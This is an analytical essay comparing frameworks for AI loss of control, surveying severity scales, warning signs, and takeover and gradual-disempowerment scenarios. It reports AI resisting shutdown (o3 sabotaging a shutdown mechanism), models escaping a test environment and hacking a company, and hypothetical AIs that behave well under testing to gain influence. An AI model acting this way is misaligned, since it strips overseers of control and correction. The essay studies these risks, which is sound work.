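Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see what researchers have in mind when they worry about losing control of AI. They looked for passages that explain in detail how an AI could cause some outcome, and kept those that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the EU Code's and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. This left 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction and count as strict. The other eight are bounded: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

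Loss of control scenarios can be graded by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). Harm can continue even after people stop the AI. For example, if an AI has released a virus that caused a pandemic, switching off the AI won't end the pandemic.

Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use the same formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

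The scale is logarithmic, with a cost of $1 scored as 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure for extinction, scored as 100. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which is a score of about 62. This is log₁₀(1.4 billion) divided by log₁₀(550 trillion), or about 9.146 / 14.740, multiplied by 100.

| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 |
| $1.4 billion (upper limit of deviation) | 62 |
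| $30 billion (cheapest of the 12 scenarios) | 71 |
| $5.5 trillion (1% of the cost of extinction) | 86 |
| $275 trillion (half the cost of extinction) | 98 |
| $550 trillion | 100 |

A logarithmic scale is the obvious choice for harms that vary this much in size, but it puts the worst outcomes close together. A disaster half as bad as extinction scores 98 out of 100. Survivors could rebuild after that disaster but not after extinction, so for an argument about existential catastrophe, the difference between 98 and 100 matters more than the difference between 0 and 98.

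The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats, which set a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment set a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore cause only a deviation on the Apollo scale, but a cyberattack that did the same damage would be a national-level event under the 2011 assessment.

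All 12 scenarios lie above the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for anything smaller. The scenarios are weak evidence about usage, because most of the works reviewed never use the term and because people who write about the dangers of future AI tend to pick dramatic examples.

A bigger problem is that severity and persistence aren't measured independently. Costing persistence separately was too difficult, so each scenario has one economic estimate for both. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues defend this by arguing that harms usually cost more the longer they last, as blackouts do, and they think the two measures nearly coincide in these scenarios.

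Severity and persistence don't always go together in other cases either. If an AI destroys $20 billion of financial records in a minute and an operator then unplugs it, the loss is severe but not persistent, yet it scores 70 on both axes. If the chess-playing agent that nobody can remove from the world's old phones wastes $10 million of electricity, it scores 47 on both axes and counts as a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. The taxonomy has no category for a loss that is mild and permanent.

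A permanent loss of human influence could look mild for a long time. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method. It would also be hard to measure in economic terms, because if AI systems permanently took over every institution while nobody died and the economy grew by 10% a year, there might be no economic loss to estimate. Their definition of strict loss of control covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, so this future could qualify. But every strict scenario whose economic cost they managed to estimate involves human extinction.

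### Grading the warning signs

A scale based on damage also gives little warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, instead grades the evidence that control is being lost. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance which signs would indicate an attack and then watch for them. The report's seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to work in training, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

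| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research and controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two or more signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
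| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale |

The same event can rank very differently on the two scales. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. This did no damage, so it would be at the bottom of the Apollo scale, but it is a clear warning sign and belongs at Level 1 or 2 on the other scale. A software fault in an AI system that cost $5 billion would be a bounded loss of control on the Apollo scale, even if the system had shown none of the seven signs.

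Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level the world is at now. They describe signs in real use as well as in research, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their definitions. The exact level is harder to determine because they join the conditions for the higher levels with "and/or" and don't explain how many must hold. For example, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. This might have been an isolated incident, which would put it at Level 2. If one condition is enough, it was at Level 4, because the models acted outside their limits and got past a safety mechanism. On the Apollo scale, it was a deviation unless it cost at least $1.4 billion.

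The levels are meant to let companies and governments agree on a response in advance. They can't do that if one rates an event yellow and the other rates it red. The delay caused by such a disagreement could be harmful, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be widely used.

### Active and passive loss

All seven signs concern what AI systems do, so they could reveal an active loss of control, in which AI undermines human control. They would not reveal a passive loss, in which people stop exercising real oversight, perhaps because they trust the AI or can no longer follow its decisions.

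Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans. If the AI disables the log that auditors rely on, the loss of control is active. Now suppose the AI decides 10,000 applications a day, and the staff have time to read only 200 and approve the other 9,800 decisions unread. This loss is passive, since the AI isn't resisting anyone and the off switch works. A tamper-proof log would help in the active case but not the passive one, where the bank needs more staff or fewer loans.

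Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* it, and compare both with the history of the Soviet Union. Citizens lost control to the political system as they gradually gave up their property and freedom of speech to the party. The system also came to exist mainly to preserve itself, an outcome that nobody had intended and no leader fully controlled.

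Passive and active loss of control can be hard to tell apart. An AI might learn that auditors skim long reports and start writing longer ones. The auditors would see the same long reports whether the AI was avoiding scrutiny or just being thorough. Passive loss also makes active loss easier, because a bank that has stopped reading its logs won't notice if one is missing.

Passive loss can also be fast. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list speed and whether anyone intended the loss as separate distinctions. A government could hand air traffic control to an AI during a one-week emergency and never take it back, while a scheming AI could spend years collecting permissions one at a time.

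Barrett and colleagues also report a disagreement about why losing control is bad. The more common view is that it is a dangerous condition that may or may not lead to harm. Others regard it as a psychological harm in its own right. For example, people who learn that nobody can switch off the AI running their water supply may live in fear even if the water stays clean. That fear would be a real harm, but not an existential catastrophe.

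### What experiments have found

Most of the experimental evidence concerns active loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI seek power and escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. The assessments follow the majority view of three of the reviewers, who judged separately whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would carry over to the real world.

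They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A disaster could be 50% likely and still be only weakly plausible in this sense if nobody had run a good experiment on it.

Six of the eight properties received the same verdict. Studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned toward models lacking situational awareness (knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in), although Uuk and colleagues found that more generous scoring could reverse this. The most common weakness was artificial test conditions, and no study scored highly on how well its results apply to real use.

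The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is already somewhat out of date. Its conclusion about situational awareness does not fit well with the *International AI Safety Report*'s more recent finding that models regularly recognise tests. OpenAI's models also broke out of their test environment about a year after the review's cut-off.

Newer studies may not settle the matter, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can spread across the internet would involve letting it try, and no responsible researcher would do that. So the evidence on the most dangerous abilities may stay weak until there is an accident. Uuk and colleagues treat weak evidence as a reason to invest in better tests, not as grounds for dismissing the risk. They exclude passive loss, so their conclusion doesn't apply to the bank's 9,800 unread loans.

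### Control as setting and reaching goals

It is less obvious what the bank has lost, since it can switch its AI off whenever it likes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell, argues that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. It defines people as being in control when they can choose realistic goals that wouldn't come about by themselves, and can reliably reach them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because nobody can win reliably without cheating. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it has lost control if it can no longer do that reliably, even if it can still switch the AI off.

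On this account, control has four requirements. The first is the ability to set and change goals. When a flood closes a road, a delivery company must be able to choose another route or cancel the trip. A company that lets an AI write its strategy can lose this ability if the AI favours whatever is easy to measure, such as revenue growth, and nobody asks whether the company still has other goals.

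Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A driver has to see a child in the road, decide to brake, and have brakes that work, and a failure at any step can cause an accident. Police forces have arrested innocent people because facial recognition software misidentified them. The officers could still decide and act, but their information was wrong.

The third requirement, "requisite variety", comes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. It means having enough different responses, and enough strength and speed, to handle whatever happens. A heating system that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard. The payments company Klarna ran into this problem with customer service. In 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its chats and resolving routine questions in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff. Klarna cut back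 on hiring, but service got worse in unusual cases, and the company later started recruiting people again.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. If 95% of questions are routine, an assistant that answers all of those and fails every difficult one has a 95% success rate. The company may not discover that it can no longer handle the other 5% until the people who could do so have left.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole where the two overlap. A delivery driver who wants to learn the guitar in the evenings doesn't threaten the company, but one who wants to steal the parcels does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy ruled out, presumably because its goal was to be helpful.

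These requirements can conflict. A company could stop its drivers from stealing by fixing every route and tracking every stop, but then the drivers could not go around a flood. AI developers face the same choice. An agent that must ask permission for everything is less likely to do something its owner dislikes, but it is also less able to cope with anything unexpected.

### Whose control, and over what

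People can lose control by this definition without any AI gaining it. Courts can check only a limited amount of evidence, and AI makes fake evidence easy to produce. If a court that can verify 1,000 documents a month receives 10,000, it can no longer reliably reach correct verdicts, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone or has the goal of running the court. People might also keep control of the things they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling every AI system.

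Chin and colleagues therefore say that a claim about control should specify who has it and at what level. If a driver steals a van full of parcels, the driver controls the van, and the company has lost control of that delivery but not of its business. If an earthquake stops most of its vans, the company may lose control of its business too. Local failures can also lead to the loss of a whole system. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five and the ship sank.

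Specifying who has control also covers a case that the EU Code's definition misses, in which a government takes over the world using AI it fully commands. The government would be in control, but everyone else would have lost control of their political future. Whether humanity has lost control in this case depends on whether "humanity" means a few rulers or everyone they rule.

A weakness of the definition is that people can count as having more control by wanting less. Suppose AI systems run every government, and people have given up on governing themselves. They want good housing and interesting hobbies, and they reliably get both. They set attainable goals and achieve them, so under this definition they seem to be in control.

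Chin and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also define control of a particular goal. People are in control of goal g if they have some means of reliably achieving g when they choose to pursue it. The people with good housing are in control of their housing but not of who governs them, because they would fail if they tried to change their government. This is true even if none of them wants to change it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power avoids the problem in the same way, because it counts the goals within a person's reach whether or not the person wants them.

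The definition is also broad enough to cover a person missing a train or a government losing an election. Chin and colleagues accept this and argue that the important question is whether the people affected can recover. They borrow from the mathematics of stability the distinction between disturbances that die away and disturbances that grow.

Suppose each failure in a society causes r further failures on average. If r is below 1, a single failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, counting the first, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, failures can keep multiplying until most of what can fail has failed. A society can therefore withstand frequent small losses of control as long as r stays well below 1, and a modest rise in r can do more harm than a large rise in the number of initial failures.

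Relying on a few AI suppliers could raise r. By late 2025, three companies had an estimated 88% of the market for business access to language models. When organisations use different systems and people, their mistakes are mostly unrelated, so a hospital in trouble can send its patients to another across town. If both hospitals depend on the same model, a fault that closes one is likely to close the other.

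## Slow takeoff and many competing AIs as test cases

A fault that spreads through hospitals with the same AI supplier could do great harm even if no AI dominates the others. Whether an existential catastrophe could also happen without a dominant AI matters most for slow takeoffs, in which rival developers have years to keep up with each other. If such a catastrophe requires a decisive strategic advantage, a slow takeoff with many competitors looks fairly safe. One defense of the older concept of decisive strategic advantage is that even a slow takeoff could produce a single winner.

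### Whether one project could still pull ahead

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one AI project might be able to take over the world even in a slow takeoff. He started from Christiano's prediction that the AI transition will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a country 30 years ahead of its rivals during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, since iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If change comes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be worth as much as 30 years was then. Such leads are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could take over the world in such a future at 30% or more.

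He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, its rivals need three years to catch up. If progress then speeds up tenfold, they can close that gap in about four months, so the leader needs 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. It could build up that many if it made most of its discoveries itself, but not if 90% of its new ideas come from public research that its rivals also read. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

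This correction makes a single winner less likely but still possible. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a slow takeoff would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. It wouldn't need to defeat the US army if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism. One commenter on the 2019 argument objected that a project that hoards its discoveries will fall behind projects that trade theirs. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as everyone else's.

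Even if all of this is right, it shows only that a slow takeoff can produce a dominant project. Someone who claims that catastrophe requires a decisive strategic advantage would also have to show that slow takeoffs without a dominant project are safe. Kokotajlo doesn't believe they are. By the time of his review, he was focusing on points of no return, and he thought the most plausible route to disaster was perhaps a version of a scenario by Christiano in which no single AI dominates.

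### Christiano's two failures

Christiano described that scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubts that a catastrophe will involve one malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He expects two other problems, which could happen together.

One problem, "going out with a whimper", arises because trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to reduce the number of reported crimes by trying many methods and keeping those that work. But discouraging victims from reporting crimes also lowers that number, so the AI may not learn to prevent crime. Similarly, companies could raise profits by manipulating their customers, and advisers could convince investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't.

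People would correct these measures for a while, but the system would eventually become too complicated to correct without AI that had similar faults. People would also be getting richer, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People could therefore lose all real influence over society without ever agreeing that things had gone wrong.

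The other problem, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence. These systems have reason to do well in training, since developers give more influence to systems that perform well. Testing for good behaviour may not help, because behaving well is the best way for such a system to gain influence while it is being tested. For years these systems might earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. But once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many failures at once, the systems would have less reason to cooperate. A war or natural disaster could start a chain of failures, and people might be unable to get rid of the systems afterwards.

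The AIs in this story only have to respond in similar ways to the same crisis. None of them needs a decisive strategic advantage, and they don't have to plan a revolt together. If ten systems each had a 10% chance of turning against people in a crisis, and their failures were independent, the chance that all ten would is one in ten billion. If they all had the same flaw from training, that chance could be as high as one in ten. The argument is therefore much weaker if developers train their systems in very different ways.

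The point of no return comes when society can no longer recover from a large failure, which is before that failure happens. People may not notice when they pass it. Christiano points out that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who have taken over all of people's work. People couldn't reverse this, because AIs would be doing almost everything in the world and wouldn't want them to.

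### Critch's production web

Critch's scenario, which resembles the machine economy in his report with Krueger, has no single culprit. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that they let it manage their staff directly, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what is happening.

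These companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices. This makes it hard to take them to court, because competition cases mainly depend on whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

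Critch tells the story in several ways. Engineers might automate their jobs before managers do, or banks might keep up by automating themselves. A country might regulate the companies strictly, but it would lose business to countries that didn't. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever produces more. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. If one company stopped, a competitor would probably take its customers. Making every AI care about human survival would help, but Critch thinks people may also have to reduce the competition.

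A faster takeoff could also lead to this kind of disaster. In one scenario, automated organisations spread through the economy within months, and three of them start to cover the Earth with factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. The three organisations divide the planet into sectors to avoid a war. Everyone dies, even though none of the three can dominate the others.

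The weakest part of Critch's story is the long period in which people could still act. They would notice polluted water well before it killed everyone, and governments have restricted profitable industries in the past. In one version, officials consider a shutdown, but it would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Such a conflict is plausible late in the story, but less so at the start, when the companies still need human customers and permits. The case for extinction therefore depends on governments failing for years to agree on rules.

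### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of civilisation even if AI systems never worked together to seize power.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.

2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought.

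3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.

4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as selling addictive products, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.

5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse.

6. If they all drift away from human interests, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

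The second claim matters most. People's influence through elections and consumer choice is easy to see, but the influence they have just because others need them is harder to notice. For example, a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Every modern state so far has depended on human labour, so there is little evidence about how well elections would work without that dependence.

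People earn wages and help decide what companies produce by spending them. If AI replaces most workers, more of the economy could serve AI-run companies that trade with each other. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer, but have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs.

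Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment because some resources are scarce. Suppose people start with all the world's income, and their income triples while the economy grows three-hundredfold. They now have only 1% of the total. If AI-run companies want farmland for power stations, they can outbid farmers for it. If food prices then rise fortyfold, a family that used to spend 10% of its income on food would need 133% of its tripled income to buy the same amount. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar path, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford what they need to survive.

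Culture has so far depended on people to create and pass on ideas. This limits how harmful a successful idea can be, because a group whose beliefs ruin its members tends to shrink. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for instance, has to keep finding converts. AI systems could produce songs, arguments and friendly conversation promoting a harmful belief without suffering from it. They could also pass ideas to each other, so an idea could spread with few human followers.

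States would also have less need for their citizens as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Citizens might still vote, but they would have less power to resist if a government ignored the result.

The most distinctive part of the argument is how these systems interact. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, which make laws and attitudes friendlier to them and so increase their profits. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal essay about reactions to the paper, Kulveit describes how people keep expecting a different system to solve the problem. They say the state will share out the wealth. If he asks why the state would still serve its citizens, they appeal to culture and democracy. If he questions those, they suggest that the economy or the government will fix the problem. Each reply is reasonable alone, but all these systems would be coming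 to depend less on people at the same time.

In *Position*, a version of the paper for a major machine learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) again contrast this process with an abrupt takeover. They don't think it is enough for each AI to do what its designers intend, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

### Would everyone lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in August 2025. He accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power anyway is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

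His economic objection is that people would still own companies and other assets after their wages disappeared. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could copy the systems so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of the computers they ran on. The systems would have little left to save, and governments could tax any surplus.

Several people, including some of the paper's authors, replied in the comments. One argued that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on dividends may have nothing left. Davidson's solution therefore relies more on the state just when the state has less reason to care about its citizens. Another commenter observed that some companies keep growing even though competition should erode their profits, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson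 conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close.

Davidson also thinks human customers would keep culture favorable to humans, because they would pay for what helps them live well. The reply was that culture shapes what customers want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have very little money, already influence political debate among much richer Americans. But another commenter pointed out that AI may make engaging content so cheap that groups defending human interests could compete even with 1% of the funding. If so, AI systems wouldn't win an argument just by producing more content.

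The hardest question is how heads of state and the owners of AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, they would want to keep it, and aligned AI could warn them of the danger and help them to reach agreements. A defender of the paper answered that people can hold formal power without real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how they spend the money. But as another commenter noted, English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, and Charles I was executed, so the example is closer to a takeover than to a gradual handover.

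A better reply is that leaders might choose to give power away. A ruler might accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting an AI do as it likes with her country afterwards. Rulers who refused such deals could fall behind those who accepted them. This could happen even if the AI deceived nobody and did exactly what it promised.

The two sides also mean different things by "aligned". Davidson imagines AI systems that tell people the truth and represent their interests. The paper's defenders have in mind AI that does what its developer wants and isn't terrible at resolving conflicts. A government's AI that faithfully serves the state as an institution might treat ministers as obstacles and reduce them to signing documents, while one that obeys the president personally could turn the country into a dictatorship. Technical success doesn't settle whom the AI should serve. Kulveit argues in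 *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that the institutions that make this choice will already be using weaker AI that has changed their incentives.

Davidson's other objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better evidence and better AI to help. This is a good reason to spend less on the problem now than on a sudden takeover, but only if people can still act once the evidence is clear. Davidson describes a scenario in which they might fail to act. In it, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival regions sell AI systems that don't seek power but use over 99% of the resources they control for their own purposes. People who reject these systems become poorer than those who accept them, and most people adopt beliefs that excuse what is happening. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely.

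His criticism is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power if AI were well aligned. It gives much less support to the old view that catastrophe requires a decisive strategic advantage, because power could end up with fifty people in rival countries and companies, none of whom could defeat the others, while eight billion people had no say.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

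In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The "decisive" hypothesis is that a sudden, large event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

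These disruptions include familiar problems such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually treat as social risks rather than existential ones. For example, fake videos might make voters distrust every election result, while cyberattacks leave power companies short of spare parts. A severe winter could then cause blackouts that no government has the public trust or equipment to handle. In the earlier model of spreading failures, each disruption would raise r, so the same winter would do more damage after each one.

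Kasirzadeh criticizes a line in which Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". She takes this to mean that existential catastrophes are sudden. But an event can be decisive because it settles the outcome, even if it happens quietly. The last day to prepare for Ord's asteroid, for example, might look like any other day. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also ends with a triggering event that makes recovery impossible, and Ord could call that event decisive. The two therefore disagree less about what a catastrophe is than they seem to from the quotation. Their difference matters more for prevention, because someone who watches only for the trigger will miss the years of damage that made it dangerous.

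Gradual disempowerment is a harder test of Ord's line because it may have no trigger. If people's influence fell by 5% a year, no single year would stand out. There could still be a last day on which recovery was realistic, but historians might place it decades apart.

Other writers often group the two slow routes together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* defines gradual loss of control in terms of small disruptions and a critical event, as Kasirzadeh does, but illustrates it with disempowerment, which doesn't need such an event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, also treats them as one class and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption fits disempowerment better than collapse. If a society fell apart in 2032, it might stop making advanced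 chips, and AI would never become good enough to take over everything people do.

### Six cases

The following table applies the concepts to six possible futures. In the second future, AI systems run companies and governments, and people live well but have no realistic way to regain power. In the fourth, an AI attack kills 20 million people before the survivors shut the AI down and rebuild. In the fifth, AI systems permanently hold 70% of control and people hold 30%. The table uses "loss of control" in the *International AI Safety Report*'s strict sense, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

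| Case | Decisive advantage? | Has humanity passed a point of no return? | Prepotent AI? | Permanent disempowerment? | People's share of control | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it transforms the Earth | Yes | Near 0% | Yes |
| Rich but powerless humans | No, if the AIs are rivals | Yes, if powerlessness is the bad outcome | Only if people couldn't undo it together | Yes | High for wealth, near 0% for decisions | Unclear |
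| Competing AIs make the Earth unliveable | No | Yes | Yes, if the AIs can resist everyone | Yes | Falls to 0% | Yes, if nobody can stop them |
| Failed AI attack kills millions | Probably not | Not for extinction | No | No | Falls, then recovers | Perhaps, for a time |
| Stable 70/30 division | Depends on why it is stable | Only if 30% is too little | Probably | No, if 30% is meaningful | 30% | Yes, for the AIs' part |
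| Small group rules through obedient AI | Yes, the group has it | No, but everyone outside the group has | No | Of most people, not of humanity | 100%, nearly all held by the group | No |

Decisive strategic advantage was designed for the case of a sudden takeover, and almost every concept covers that case. Prepotence covers it only if the AI also greatly changes the Earth, because an AI might rule people without doing so.

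Rich but powerless humans are harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for people who are numerous and prosperous but permanently disempowered, though widespread automation alone isn't enough. These people may fail to regain power only because they can't agree to try. If everyone together could still replace the AI systems, the systems aren't prepotent, even though such agreement is unrealistic. It is also unclear whether this counts as loss of control, because each AI might obey its own operator while people as a whole have no influence. Kulveit and colleagues don't call their scenario "AI loss of control", but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats it as much the same thing.

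Competing AIs that make the Earth unliveable are the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI catastrophe requires a decisive strategic advantage. Everyone dies, yet no AI or group ever dominates. Critch's companies become prepotent once they can defend themselves against all of humanity. Anyone who wants to keep the requirement has to argue that this case is impossible or extremely unlikely, or stretch the concept of decisive strategic advantage to cover AI systems as a class.

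The AI in the failed attack probably had no decisive advantage, since it lost, although it might have had one and made a mistake. People passed a point of no return for saving the 20 million, but not for saving humanity. The AI did have what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, which requires only the ability to cause ten million deaths. Whether people lost control depends on what it took to stop the AI. If engineers shut it down in an hour, they regained control easily, despite the deaths. If they had to destroy half the world's data centres, regaining control itself did extreme damage.

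In the stable division, whether the AI systems have a decisive advantage depends on why they don't take the other 30%. They may have one that they aren't using if they could take the rest but choose not to, but they don't have one if people could do them too much damage. Scott Alexander discusses a similar case on his blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with Kokotajlo. He compares people to Native American tribes, which lost their wars with European settlers but still hold some land and legal rights. He suggests that this is partly because some Europeans had moral objections to taking everything, partly because the tribes could still have done damage by resisting, and partly because other minorities would fear for their own rights.

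AI systems might not share the moral objections, and people's ability to do damage would shrink as AI grew stronger. The last reason could hold if there were many kinds of AI that needed allies. But if all copies of each company's model had the same goals, there might be only three to ten blocs, which could make treaties with each other and leave people out. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance to a future in which misaligned AI systems obey laws that also protect people.

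If the division did last, it would fit some of the concepts but not others. AI systems would hold 70% of control and no human could direct them or take it back, so that part of the world would meet the definition of loss of control. The systems would also be prepotent if they had transformed much of the Earth in ways people couldn't reverse. But people with a secure 30% could still run their own societies and influence the future, so they would not be permanently disempowered unless "meaningful" influence requires more than that.

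The small ruling group is the opposite case. It has a decisive strategic advantage, but its AI isn't prepotent, because an AI is prepotent only if all humans acting together couldn't stop it, and the rulers could switch this one off immediately. For the same reason, humanity as a whole hasn't passed a point of no return, although everyone outside the group may have. If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment is more likely to end with a small ruling group than with rich humans who are all equally powerless.

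This verdict could change even if the AI stayed the same. If the rulers ordered it to preserve their system forever and obey nobody else, and then died, the AI would become prepotent and outside anyone's control while still following those orders, and humanity as a whole would be permanently disempowered.

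## How probability estimates change with the concept

Two forecasters can expect the same things to happen and still report different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because they disagree about which futures count as one. Suppose they both imagine the same 100 equally likely futures. In 4 of them, one AI permanently takes over the world, and in another 3, several AI systems do. In 6 more, people gradually and permanently lose their influence without any takeover. In a further 10, people seriously lose control of AI but later regain it. Nothing of the kind happens in the remaining 77.

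| What counts as a catastrophe | Futures | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates the world | 4 | 4% |
| AI takeover, by one system or several | 4 + 3 | 7% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 4 + 3 + 6 | 13% |
| Serious loss of control, even if people regain it | 4 + 3 + 6 + 10 | 23% |

Someone who reports a 4% risk and someone who reports 23% could agree about each of these futures. A government that heard both figures might fund research to find out who was right, but no discovery about AI would settle which futures to count. This confusion is common with "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

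Extinction can overlap with several categories in the table. Suppose everyone dies in 2 of the 4 futures with a single dominant AI, in 1 of the 3 with several, and in 1 of the 6 with a gradual loss of influence. The risk of extinction is then 4%, the same as the risk of domination by one AI, but only 2 futures involve both. Two people can therefore give the same probability of catastrophe while worrying about different sets of futures.

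A point of no return doesn't belong in the table either, because it concerns when people lose the ability to prevent an outcome, not whether the outcome happens. It changes the figures mainly when a forecast has a deadline. Suppose 2 of the 7 takeovers happen by 2035 and 5 happen later, but in 3 of those 5, people can no longer prevent the takeover by the time 2035 arrives. The risk of a takeover by 2035 is then 2%, while the risk of passing the point of no return by 2035 is 5%. Without a deadline, both risks are 7%, unless people sometimes pass the point of no return and escape by luck.

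### Three wordings in one survey

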